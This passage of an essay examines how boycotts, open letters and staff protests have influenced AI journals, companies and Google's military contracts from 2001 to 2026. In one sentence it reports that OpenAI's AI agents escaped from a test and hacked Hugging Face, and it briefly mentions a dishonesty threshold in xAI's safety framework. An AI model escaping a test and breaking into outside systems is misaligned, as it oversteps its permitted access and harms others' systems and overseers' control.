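The boycotts of KAIST and NeurIPS aimed to change what an institution did. In October 2001, by contrast, forty editorial board members of the journal *Machine Learning* resigned together to support a competitor, without bargaining for anything.

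They objected to restricted access. Researchers wrote, reviewed and edited the papers for little or no pay, and the publisher, Kluwer, then charged universities $1,050 a year to read them. The editors said in their open letter that a journal should serve its intellectual community first, and that the internet had made restricted access unnecessary. They pointed readers to the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR), which put all its papers online for free. The signatories included Hinton, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks.

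Leslie Kaelbling, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded JMLR the year before the resignations. The resignations gave it standing, which a new journal usually takes many years to build. Authors want to publish where respected people will judge their work, and forty respected people had just announced that JMLR was such a place.

A refusal normally fails if the work moves elsewhere, but these editors wanted good papers to move to a journal that anyone could read. They also lost little by resigning, since they could do the same work for JMLR and keep their standing among their colleagues.

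The change has lasted. NeurIPS (2026) announced that it would present 88 papers from journals at its December conference. Sixteen came from JMLR and 64 from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a free sister journal that started in 2022. The resignations did not close *Machine Learning*, which Springer now publishes, or make its publisher give up subscriptions. The habit of posting papers online before publication also contributed to free access, and it spread through the field regardless of what journals did.

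### The *Nature Machine Intelligence* pledge

The precedent encouraged a much larger refusal in 2018. Springer Nature had announced that it would launch a subscription journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, in January 2019. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, who had been one of the forty editors, organised a public statement against it. More than 3,000 researchers promised not to submit to the journal, review for it or edit it. They cited the 2001 resignations and said they saw no role for closed-access journals or journals that charge authors in the future of machine learning.

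The publisher replied that a highly selective journal is expensive to produce, and that spreading the cost among many readers was fairer than charging a few authors. This is a reasonable answer to people who want journals funded by author fees, but a weaker one to people who already had JMLR, which relied on volunteers and charged neither readers nor authors.

*Nature Machine Intelligence* launched on schedule. Its impact factor, roughly the average number of citations a recent article receives in a year, has been around 20, several times that of JMLR. This shows that the journal attracted good papers despite the pledge, though they aren't necessarily better than JMLR's, because citation rates differ between fields.

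There are two likely reasons. *Nature* journals employ professional editors, so a promise not to edit hardly affected the publisher, whereas *Machine Learning* had relied on academics to edit it. The journal could also draw on authors outside the group that signed, and those who had never heard of the 2001 resignations had little reason to honour the pledge. It publishes a lot of work applying machine learning to biology, chemistry, medicine and robotics, and in many of those fields a paper in a *Nature* journal helps a career considerably.

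The signatories arguably got part of what they wanted. The journal has not become an outlet of record for machine learning, which their statement warned against. Most of the field's central papers still appear at conferences such as NeurIPS, where anyone can read them. But researchers already published there before the pledge and would probably have continued without it.

Complying would also have been expensive for Springer Nature. The signatories objected to how it made money and offered no way of charging for the journal that would satisfy them. The publisher could sensibly risk losing some authors rather than give up the revenue.

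### The criminality paper, 2020

In May 2020 Harrisburg University, in Pennsylvania, issued a press release about software that its researchers said could predict from a photograph of someone's face whether they were likely to be a criminal. They claimed 80% accuracy and no racial bias, and the release said that a Springer Nature book series would publish their paper.

In June, the Coalition for Critical Technology organised an open letter that more than 2,000 researchers and practitioners eventually signed. Their main argument was that a system like this learns from records of arrests and convictions, which depend on where the police patrol, whom they stop and how courts treat defendants. A program that matched those records perfectly would have learned who gets arrested or convicted, not who commits crimes, and no adjustment to the program would fix that. The signatories wanted Springer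 to withdraw its offer of publication, explain its review and condemn this kind of research. They also asked all publishers to refuse similar studies.

Springer said it had never accepted the paper. By its account, the authors had submitted it to a conference whose proceedings Springer was to publish, the series editor had decided on 16 June, after peer review, to reject it, and the authors had learned of this on 22 June, just as the letter was coming out.

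If Springer's dates are right, the letter can't have caused the rejection. But thousands of people demanded that Springer drop the paper, and within about a day Springer confirmed that it would not appear. Anyone who saw only the headlines would have concluded that the letter caused the rejection. Campaigners also have a strong incentive to count such a case as a win.

Earlier criticism might have made a difference, though. Researchers attacked the press release on social media in May, and the university took it down. The reviewers or the editor could have seen this before 16 June, but they could equally have rejected the paper because it was bad. Springer kept the reviews confidential, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. The letter may have had more effect on later authors and editors, who now knew that a paper like this would bring them a lot of trouble, but that effect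 is hard to measure because it would show up as papers that were never submitted.

Even a rejection caused by critics would only have stopped publication. The researchers could still have posted the paper online or offered the software to police forces. The same limit applies to NeurIPS's current rule against research "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems" (NeurIPS, 2026). The rule gives academics who need conference papers for promotion a reason to avoid such work, but an arms company doesn't need the conference's approval, and its engineers could probably publish the useful parts as research on object tracking.

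### What makes a boycott easy to end

A specific demand helps because both sides can tell when it has been met. KAIST knew that one statement from its president would probably end the boycott, and the signatories had agreed in writing on what they were waiting for. If they had only condemned military research, each signatory would have had a different idea of what KAIST needed to do. KAIST would then have had less reason to offer anything, since some would have continued the boycott regardless.

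The target must also need the people who are refusing. Walsh sensibly addressed his letter to KAIST rather than Hanwha. A university that wants an international reputation needs foreign academics to work with its staff and speak well of it, while an arms company can do without them. The people refusing can also be the more dependent side. The researchers who refused Google's money after the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru left the company probably needed the grants more than Google needed to give them.

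Finally, complying has to cost less than the boycott is likely to. To take invented figures, suppose the organisers of a conference think there is a one in five chance that a boycott will cost them $500,000 in lost fees and extra work. The expected loss is $100,000, which justifies rewriting a paragraph of the handbook but not spending $2 million to move the foundation to another country. The example shows why the same protest can win a correction in four days but fail to win a larger concession.

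Organisers face a difficult choice because the demands a target will accept most readily are often the ones that require the least change. Walsh could have asked KAIST to publish the centre's project list or to let an outside researcher inspect its work once a year. Either would have made the promise much easier to check. But KAIST would also have been more likely to refuse, especially with a defence contractor as its partner, and the boycott might then have lasted long enough for the signatories to lose interest.

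## Does public criticism by peers change what is released or lobbied for?

Public criticism is easier to start than a boycott, because one researcher can post an objection without refusing any work or waiting for others to join. Since 2022, AI companies have withdrawn a demo, published overdue safety documents and changed their position on proposed laws after criticism from researchers, but they have very rarely given up a model.

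Like other reputational sanctions, criticism hurts a company only if it reaches people whose support the company needs. At frontier companies, the most important of these people are probably the researchers. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reports that an OpenAI investor thinks AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers.

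Criticism also reaches customers, usually through the press. Even a journalist who can't evaluate a language model can easily report that a professor caught it inventing a reference. It is harder to tell whether customers then leave. Everything PR's *Does ChatGPT Donate to Trump?* (2026) reports that 700,000 people have pledged to cancel ChatGPT, according to QuitGPT, a campaign against OpenAI. The figure is the campaign's own, and people who pledged may not have cancelled.

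Company researchers go to conferences to present papers, hire people and find collaborators, so they depend on the good opinion of people who work elsewhere. Researchers who expect to change jobs every few years have reason to care about that opinion even if their current employer does not.

### Galactica and GPT-4chan, 2022

Meta put a demo of Galactica online on 15 November 2022. It said the language model, which was trained on scientific papers, could "store, combine and reason about scientific knowledge". Users found that it wrote fluent articles containing invented facts. Michael Black, a computer scientist, warned that such text would slip into real scientific submissions and be hard to detect. Enric Domingo, a machine learning engineer, at first called Galactica a very interesting tool, but after more tests he suspected its references were inaccurate or mostly missing (Silicon Republic).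 Researcher Willie Agnew noted that it returned nothing for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS".

Meta took the demo down early on 17 November. It thanked the community for its feedback and said it had paused the demo, and some of its employees implied that the criticism was the reason (Vice). Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, defended the project, comparing it to a driving assistant, which helps drivers but does not replace them (The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022)).

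The criticism almost certainly caused Meta to withdraw the Galactica demo. The withdrawal came within two days, and Meta itself mentioned the feedback. A year later, a member of the team, quoted in Willison (2023), said that its only eight people were overstretched and had released the demo without checks. They had wanted to learn what scientific questions people would ask, and the team member admitted that they should have known better. This helps explain why the demo was so easy to attack and why Meta did not fight harder to keep it.

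However, Meta gave up very little by withdrawing the Galactica demo. The demo was free, and the code remained publicly available, as Snoswell and Burgess (2022) pointed out in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*. Two weeks after the withdrawal, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also invented facts and references. Researchers made many of the same complaints, but ChatGPT gained a million users within days and OpenAI kept it online.

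Yannic Kilcher, a researcher with a popular YouTube channel, built GPT-4chan on his own. He trained an open language model on more than three years of posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, many of them racist or antisemitic. He then used bots to post thousands of the model's messages on the board without telling its users. In June 2022 he published a video about the experiment and put the model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

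Other researchers objected within days. Hugging Face restricted access to the model, then disabled downloads, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company did not support the experiment. After these restrictions, the computer scientist Percy Liang and the political philosopher Rob Reich, both at Stanford University, published a statement condemning what Kilcher had done. More than 300 people signed it. They accepted that there were good reasons to train a model on toxic text, such as learning to detect it, but saw no reasonable case for deploying the bots on a forum.

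The statement therefore can't have caused the removal, though the earlier complaints probably did. Its signatories were instead trying to help create shared norms about releasing models, which they thought the field lacked. It's hard to say whether they succeeded, as with the letter against the criminality paper.

Critics had little influence over Kilcher, who had no large employer for them to embarrass and may well have gained viewers from the controversy. Hugging Face was much easier to influence because it relied on developers' goodwill and lost almost nothing by disabling one free model. Copies of GPT-4chan continued to circulate elsewhere.

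### The missing safety documents of 2025

AI companies usually publish a model card or system card with each model they release, describing what the model can do, how they tested it and what risks they found. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies including Google and Elon Musk's xAI promised to be open about their risk assessments.

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, according to Promptfoo (2025), but did not publish a model card. On 2 April a spokesperson said the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later Google still had not published a card, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company appeared to have broken its promises.

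Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after launching the model. In it, Google promised a report on dangerous capabilities soon and a detailed technical report once the 2.5 models were generally available. One AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome" (Kahn and Nolan, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, 2025). Google published the technical report in June.

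Google had said the model card was coming before most of the criticism appeared, so the critics probably affected its timing at most. Google was faster with Gemini 3 Pro, whose card Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates to 18 November 2025, the day the model launched. The improvement looks lasting, but criticism may not have caused it. California had by then passed SB 53, which required large developers to publish a safety report with each new frontier model from January 2026.

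xAI was slower. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, a day after its Grok chatbot had posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". There was no safety report, and xAI did not answer questions about whether one existed (Fortune (2025)). Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then working at OpenAI, called the company's conduct "completely irresponsible" and complained that it had published neither a system card nor any information about tests for dangerous capabilities (Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*). Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called it reckless.

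On 20 August, six weeks after the release, xAI published a risk management framework and its first model card. The framework set a limit for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. xAI would release a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. AI Lab Watch objected in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment.

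The criticism in July was probably not the main reason for these documents. xAI had published a draft framework in February and was already months late with the final version. At the end of July it signed the safety chapter of a European Union code of practice, which calls for a framework and a report on each model. The critics probably made further delay more embarrassing, but if xAI had been anxious to satisfy them, it would not have waited six weeks.

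### Criticism from rivals

Barak and Marks worked for xAI's competitors, which stood to gain if customers left Grok. Barak raised this himself, saying it had made him reluctant to comment but that his complaint wasn't about competition.

His motives matter little for his main claim, because anyone could confirm that there was no system card. They matter more for a judgement such as "reckless", which depends partly on what a company has done in private. A rival's employee may be too quick to assume the worst.

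By saying publicly that companies must publish system cards, Barak also made it more awkward for his own employer, OpenAI, to skip the next one. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card in April 2025, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. But a company that already writes these documents gains when they become standard, because its competitors then have to bear the same expense. This benefit is a reason to ask whether the documents are useful, but it doesn't show that they are useless.

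A more serious problem is that researchers can criticise a competitor more safely than they can criticise their own managers. The public may therefore hear many true complaints from researchers about competitors but few about their own employers. Researchers who do criticise their employer have more to lose and are harder to dismiss as self-interested.

### OpenAI's politics in 2026

Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It has campaigned against candidates who want stricter AI regulation, including Alex Bores, a New York legislator who lost a congressional primary. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave it $25 million. The group said the couple would give another $25 million in 2026 (Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

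OpenAI employees saw the gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that, at a tense meeting in May, they pressed Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, to explain how OpenAI was connected to Leading the Future. On 1 June OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), which stated that Brockman had acted in a personal capacity and that no outside political group spoke for the company. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, publicly welcomed the statement and said he disliked a lot of what he had heard about Leading the Future.

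Ten days later Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He had no plans to give more "at this time". The public learned of this only on 30 September, from The New York Times.

This is better evidence than most cases offer, because Brockman explained his decision in a message meant for his own staff. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, credits the employees. But Brockman was writing to people he had annoyed, and had an obvious reason to tell them that their feelings counted. The money was also overdue before the May meeting, since Leading the Future had said in February that it would arrive by the end of March. Brockman may already have had doubts, perhaps because of earlier complaints, or he may have been slow to pay.

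Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, puts more weight on public opinion, which had turned so strongly against AI and data centres that any link with the group was "almost poisonous". Some of the evidence for this came too late to explain the decision. For example, about 100 Democratic campaign workers signed a letter against the group's money in September, three months after Brockman's message. Still, Brockman had complained that the group "keeps reflecting on the company", so he was thinking about outsiders as well as staff.

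After the concession, Leading the Future kept the Brockmans' first $25 million and had another $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. Stan notes that some OpenAI employees responded in July by promising a combined $200,000 or slightly more to the Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC. That is less than 1% of what Brockman had already given to the other side.

The June statement may also have reassured employees more than it should have. Nathan Leamer, who runs an advocacy group affiliated with Leading the Future, told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project. Leading the Future said neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI also denied donating to Leamer's group.

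OpenAI's position on state laws changed in the same months. In April it backed SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would have protected developers of frontier models from liability if a model killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, or caused more than $1 billion in property damage (Fortune, 2026). Employees expressed disappointment, and within weeks OpenAI had dropped its support for the bill and endorsed a much stricter one, SB 315. SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July, requires leading developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to have independent auditors check every year that they are following those plans (NYU Stern, *Show Your Work*, 2026).

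In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 9 September it endorsed four more California bills, including two on auditing. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors.

Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with legislators. OpenAI explains the change differently. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that the company had reconsidered some bills because of a recent jump in what its models could do. A spokesperson told Curi that internal debate was good, but that OpenAI's policy positions ultimately depended on what it saw in its own technology. People close to the AI companies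 told Curi that executives were adapting to a political backlash and to safety incidents, and that they preferred to help write regulation because some now seemed inevitable.

The dates help separate these explanations. OpenAI changed sides in Illinois shortly after its employees complained, and before it disclosed in July that its AI agents had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. Staff pressure is therefore a plausible cause of that change, although Anthropic had also publicly opposed SB 3444 in April, which made OpenAI look worse by comparison. The California endorsements came after the hack. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) connects the August request to those incidents, which explain it at least as well as staff pressure does.

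OpenAI's endorsement of the two auditing bills also came late. California's legislature had passed SB 813 on 30 August (California State Senate's *In The News*), and the governor signed both bills on the day OpenAI endorsed them (Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026)). OpenAI could at most have influenced his decision to sign. The bills mainly determine who may carry out audits, so supporting them committed the company to much less than supporting SB 315, which makes audits compulsory.

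The explanations may also overlap. Researchers are usually the first to see that a new model is much more capable, and if this alarms them, they are likely to argue for stricter rules. Management could then truthfully attribute its change of mind to the technology, even though the researchers could also truthfully claim credit for it. One person close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy. This source had no wish to flatter the researchers, but may have found it convenient to blame them for the company's new positions.

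OpenAI tolerated much of this criticism, though on 1 October it announced it had dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

### Why documents are easier to win than cancelled models

Meta could withdraw a free demo and lose only some publicity. A safety document takes a few people's time, and a statement distancing a company from a super PAC takes less. A company that cancelled a finished model would have to write off the cost of training it and would lose customers to competitors. Google and xAI kept Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 available while their critics waited for the safety documents. A company did disable GPT-4chan, but it had not built the model and was not selling it.

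Critics who want a company to publish a document can often cite its promise to do so. Google had said it would publish risk assessments, so its critics only had to show that it had not. No company had promised to withhold a model because outside researchers disliked it, and researchers do not always want models withheld. In 2019, many criticized OpenAI for releasing GPT-2 in stages.

A company can also respond to demands for a document by publishing a poor one, as critics thought Google and xAI had done, or keep publishing documents but promise less in them. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments as their models grew more powerful. xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh in the institute's ranking and received a failing grade (Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026)).

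Even a poor document is useful to critics, however. AI Lab Watch could criticize xAI's limit on dishonesty only because xAI had published it. In California, failing to publish a document may now also be illegal. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said in September 2026 that OpenAI had released its latest models without the risk assessments it had committed to publish, and may have violated the state's AI safety law (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI could be fined, whereas Google risked only embarrassment when critics made much the same complaint about it the year before.

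## Why did staff protest at Google succeed in 2018 and fail later?

After a staff protest in 2018, Google gave up the US Defense Department as a paying customer, a bigger concession than a late safety document or a withdrawn demo. In 2026 it signed a much broader agreement with the department, although about 1,000 employees objected. Comparing the same company at two times avoids some of the differences that confuse comparisons between companies, but Google, its rivals and the government all changed in those eight years.

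### Project Maven

The Defense Department started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts cope with the images from its 1,100 drones. Google's software would label buildings and other objects in the footage. Google said the software only flagged images for people to review and was meant to save lives. Critics replied that the reviewers were looking for targets.

Google signed an 18-month contract that September and worked through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor. The terms barred press releases unless both sides agreed. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, later told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million, but internal emails in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) put Google's share at $15 million. In the same emails, a member of the defence sales team expected spending to reach $250 million a year, though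 it is unclear whether she meant that all of it would go to Google. She also linked Maven to the Pentagon's wider move to cloud computing, apparently meaning JEDI, a contract worth $10 billion over ten years. The Pentagon was already speeding up a security certification that Google needed for other government work.

Google therefore stood to lose much more than $9 million, but not enough to hurt it. Its parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $111 billion in 2017, and $250 million is less than 0.25% of that.

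Most staff outside the cloud division heard about Maven only in February 2018, when questions began to spread on internal message boards. Gizmodo and The Intercept reported on the project in March. Employees then signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". The letter had more than 3,000 signatures in April and over 4,000 by June, or roughly 5% of full-time staff.

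Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) describes how nine influential engineers in the cloud division had gone further. They refused to build an "air gap", which physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's and which Google needed to compete for sensitive military work. According to one person, Urs Hölzle, the company's top technical executive, heard their objections and said the feature would be postponed. Another said the group had got the feature's scope reduced. The work was not very difficult and Google could easily have given it to others, so the nine had less power to block the feature than it seemed. Their example mattered more, because colleagues treated them as heroes and several current and former employees thought it set off the larger protest.

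Management first tried to persuade the staff. Greene defended Maven at a meeting and organised debates with speakers on both sides. In April she said she was sorry that Google had signed the contract without having ethical principles in place, and promised that it would take on no similar work until it had them, according to Fortune (2018).

This did not satisfy everyone. In May about a dozen employees resigned, and several told Gizmodo (2018) that executives had become less open and less willing to listen. One could no longer recommend Google as a place to work, which is worrying for a company trying to recruit scarce engineers. That month more than 90 academics published a letter against the project, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*. By 1 June it had over 700 signatures.

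That day Greene told the cloud staff there would be no follow-on contract. She said Google would not choose to pursue Maven now because the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to Gizmodo's account of the meeting, quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). Wakabayashi and Shane (2018), in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees*, also wrote that Google hoped to head off a rebellion.

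This is about as strong as evidence of causation gets in these disputes, because the person in charge of the contract had wanted the work and gave the backlash as the reason. It doesn't show how much of the backlash that worried her came from employees and how much from the press. Google had feared bad publicity before most of its staff knew about the contract. In September 2017, Fei-Fei Li, its chief cloud scientist, warned colleagues by email that military AI was "red meat to the media". But pressure from employees and pressure from the press are hard to separate, since leaks from employees kept the story in the news.

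Greene's public explanation a week later was milder. In *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* (Greene, 2018), she acknowledged the calls to cancel but wrote that "Google Cloud honors its contracts", so Google would keep working on Maven until March 2019. The company published its AI Principles the same day. They ruled out AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, but SecurityWeek's *Google Won't Use Artificial Intelligence for Weapons* notes that Pichai also promised to keep working with the military in many other areas. The protesters had asked for immediate cancellation and a ban on all warfare technology, so they got much, but not all, of what they wanted.

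### Who did the work instead

Project Maven survived. In early 2019 Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, told staff that another technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers, according to an email obtained by The Intercept (2019). Lawfare reports that the Maven team also kept using Google's algorithms while a different company maintained them. Palantir then became the main contractor, and the ceiling on its Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025 (CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*). By March 2026 every regional US military command was using the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

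Employees who wanted Google to stay out of the weapons business got what they wanted for more than six years, but those who wanted to keep AI out of drone targeting achieved at most a delay.

Google also withdrew from the bidding for JEDI in October 2018. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and it lacked the certifications for parts of the contract. The engineers who refused to build the air gap may have been part of the reason it lacked them. But Amazon and Microsoft were already certified to hold classified data, so Google might well have lost anyway. Google has since built air-gapped cloud services and sells them to governments.

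### Dragonfly, the walkout and the ethics council

The protest over Maven was the first of several. In August 2018 The Intercept revealed Dragonfly, a secret project to build a censored search engine for China. About 1,400 employees signed a letter demanding more say over such work. Two of them wrote, in a message that Belfield quotes, that relying on staff to organise against each bad project was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". In July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had terminated Dragonfly. American politicians had also attacked the project, so employees deserve only part of the credit.

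The biggest protest was over Google's handling of sexual harassment, not AI. In November 2018, about 20,000 employees and contractors walked out shortly after The New York Times reported that an executive accused of misconduct had left with $90 million. Within a week Google stopped forcing employees with harassment claims into private arbitration, and a few months later it dropped the requirement for other disputes too. Contractors did not get the same guarantee from their own employers.

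In March 2019 Google announced an outside council to advise it on AI ethics. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove her because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it. The protest succeeded quickly, but Google gave up little, since it had not yet begun to rely on the council's advice.

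### Google pushes back

Management had meanwhile started to make protest harder. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, said that Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network (Beatrice Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). In August 2019 new guidelines told staff to avoid disruptive political arguments at work. That November Google dismissed four employees who had been active in protests and organising. It accused them of searching for and sharing documents they did not need for their jobs, but they called the dismissals retaliation. A year later the US labour board issued a complaint accusing Google of unlawfully spying on workers and dismissing some of them. Timnit Gebru, another well-known internal critic, left in December 2020.

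The company was also returning to military customers. The Intercept (2019) reported that Gradient Ventures, a Google investment arm, gave money and technical help to startups that sold AI to the Pentagon and the police, which worried some employees. In 2021 Google sought a large Pentagon cloud contract that had replaced JEDI. Michael Brown, a Pentagon official, said protesters had caught Google's managers "flat-footed" in 2018, and Fortune (2021) took him to mean that the managers were now better prepared. Brown didn't speak for Google, but he was right about the result, as the Pentagon gave Google a share of the contract in December 2022.

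In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion agreement to supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. Staff at both companies objected from the start. In April 2024 some of the Google protesters occupied offices in New York and California, including the office of the head of Google Cloud. Police arrested nine people, and Google dismissed about 50 employees. The company said it had confirmed that each of them took part in the disruption, while the organisers said some had only been watching.

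An employee deciding whether to sign a letter might have thought about the dismissals that followed the occupation, even though signing a letter is much less disruptive and the dismissals don't prove that Google would have punished people for it.

About 200 people at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, signed an internal letter the next month asking the company to end its contracts with military organisations. They made up about 5% of the laboratory's staff, about the same share that had opposed Maven across Google. Time reported in August that the signatories had received no meaningful response.

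On 4 February 2025 Google removed the promise not to build weapons or intrusive surveillance from its AI Principles. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, and James Manyika, another Google executive, said that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The revised text still committed Google to human oversight and to "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

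### The 2026 Pentagon agreement

In early 2026 the Defense Department wanted AI companies to accept any lawful use of their models on its classified networks. Anthropic refused. The department labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Anthropic challenged this in court. OpenAI and xAI accepted the department's terms.

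Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, spent two months trying to stop Google from doing the same, as he describes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner). More than 250 DeepMind employees signed the petition he organised to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Turner thought Dean was important enough to stop the deal, or at least force restrictions into it, by threatening to leave. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic but, by Turner's account, did not take a firm stand against Google's own contract. Some Google staff had also signed, with OpenAI employees, the open letter "We Will Not Be Divided".

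On 27 April more than 600 employees asked Pichai in a public letter to reject the agreement. Google signed it hours later, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The letter had about 1,000 signatures a week later, while management told staff in a memo that Google "proudly" worked with the military. On 1 May the department named Google as one of eight companies with agreements covering classified networks.

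The contract says that Google's AI is "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Google also cannot veto a lawful use, and must adjust its safety filters if the government asks. Google can argue that elected governments should decide how to defend their countries, and that a supplier that refuses normal terms takes on legal and commercial risks. According to Turner, Hassabis maintained that Google's AI principles had not changed, which is hard to reconcile with the promise Google deleted the year before.

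### Resignations and a union

Since May the opposition has mostly taken the form of resignations and a union campaign. Turner left, and published his account in July. A Google director who resigned over the military contracts said that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). In October Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, left over the Pentagon agreement and Nimbus. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she had joined in 2023 to work on electricity grids and had used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal. *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarises a BBC report that other staff had resigned or were preparing to.

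Not every departure was a protest. Dean left in August, on the day Hassabis moved from chief executive of DeepMind to chairman. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026) linked the upheaval to problems with the lab's products and workload. Turner was glad Dean had left, because Dean had signed a pledge against autonomous weapons in 2018, but acknowledged that no public information tied his departure to the Pentagon.

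DeepMind's British staff have meanwhile sought union recognition through a legal process. On 12 November two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot on recognition. It would cover about 1,000 staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). A union official said management had treated earlier talks as a "box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to both supporters and opponents. By 1 December organisers expected a vote soon and hoped that more than half of the office, which they put at 1,200 people, would take part (Steinhorn, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, 2026).

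The organisers want a contractual right to refuse work on ethical grounds, for example on technology that lets armies automate killing. Winning the ballot would not give them this, because the British procedure only requires an employer that loses to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays. Still, the union would give employees an organisation that Google couldn't close down as it had closed the mailing lists. A new law has also given British unions a right to enter workplaces, and Google has agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its offices (Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

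In *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, Wilkins (2026) reported in November that DeepMind employees in London were also increasingly frustrated with legally binding limits on what they could say publicly.

### Why the result was different

Several things differed between the two disputes:

| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified agreement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
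| Work | Labelling objects in drone images | Any lawful use of Google's Gemini models |
| Signatures | Over 4,000, about 5% of full-time staff | About 1,000, roughly half a percent of Alphabet's staff |
| What protesters needed from Google | To let a contract expire | To turn down a contract, then to break it |
| Rivals | Amazon also competed for Maven | OpenAI and xAI had signed, and Anthropic had refused |
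| Cost of refusing | Lost sales | Lost sales, and possibly the treatment Anthropic got |
| Result | No renewal, and a pledge on weapons | Agreement signed and defended |

The third row gets too little attention. Google did not break its contract in 2018 either, and the protesters won because they had nine months before it expired. In 2026 the public letter came out on the day Google signed the new agreement. Anyone who signed the letter after that was asking Google to break a contract, which it had refused to do even when the protest was four times as large. It would be fairer to compare 2018 with what Google does if the new agreement comes up for renewal.

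Employees also had less project-specific work to refuse by 2026. For Maven, Google engineers kept adapting their software to the needs of Air Force analysts, and 50 people on the project met a visiting general in October 2017. If enough of them had stopped working, the customer would have noticed. In 2026 the Pentagon was mainly buying access to a model Google had already built for everyone, so an engineer who objected might have had to stop working on Gemini altogether. Google still needs people to adjust the safety filters, but far fewer than it needed for Maven.

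Laura Nolan blames layoffs and cost-cutting for much of the staff's weakness, and a DeepMind researcher said automation had also made organising harder. Google cut about 12,000 jobs in 2023, so fear of losing one could easily explain why fewer people signed. But it can't explain why Google returned to military work, because the company signed the Nimbus contract and pursued the Pentagon's cloud contract in 2021, when technology companies were competing fiercely for staff.

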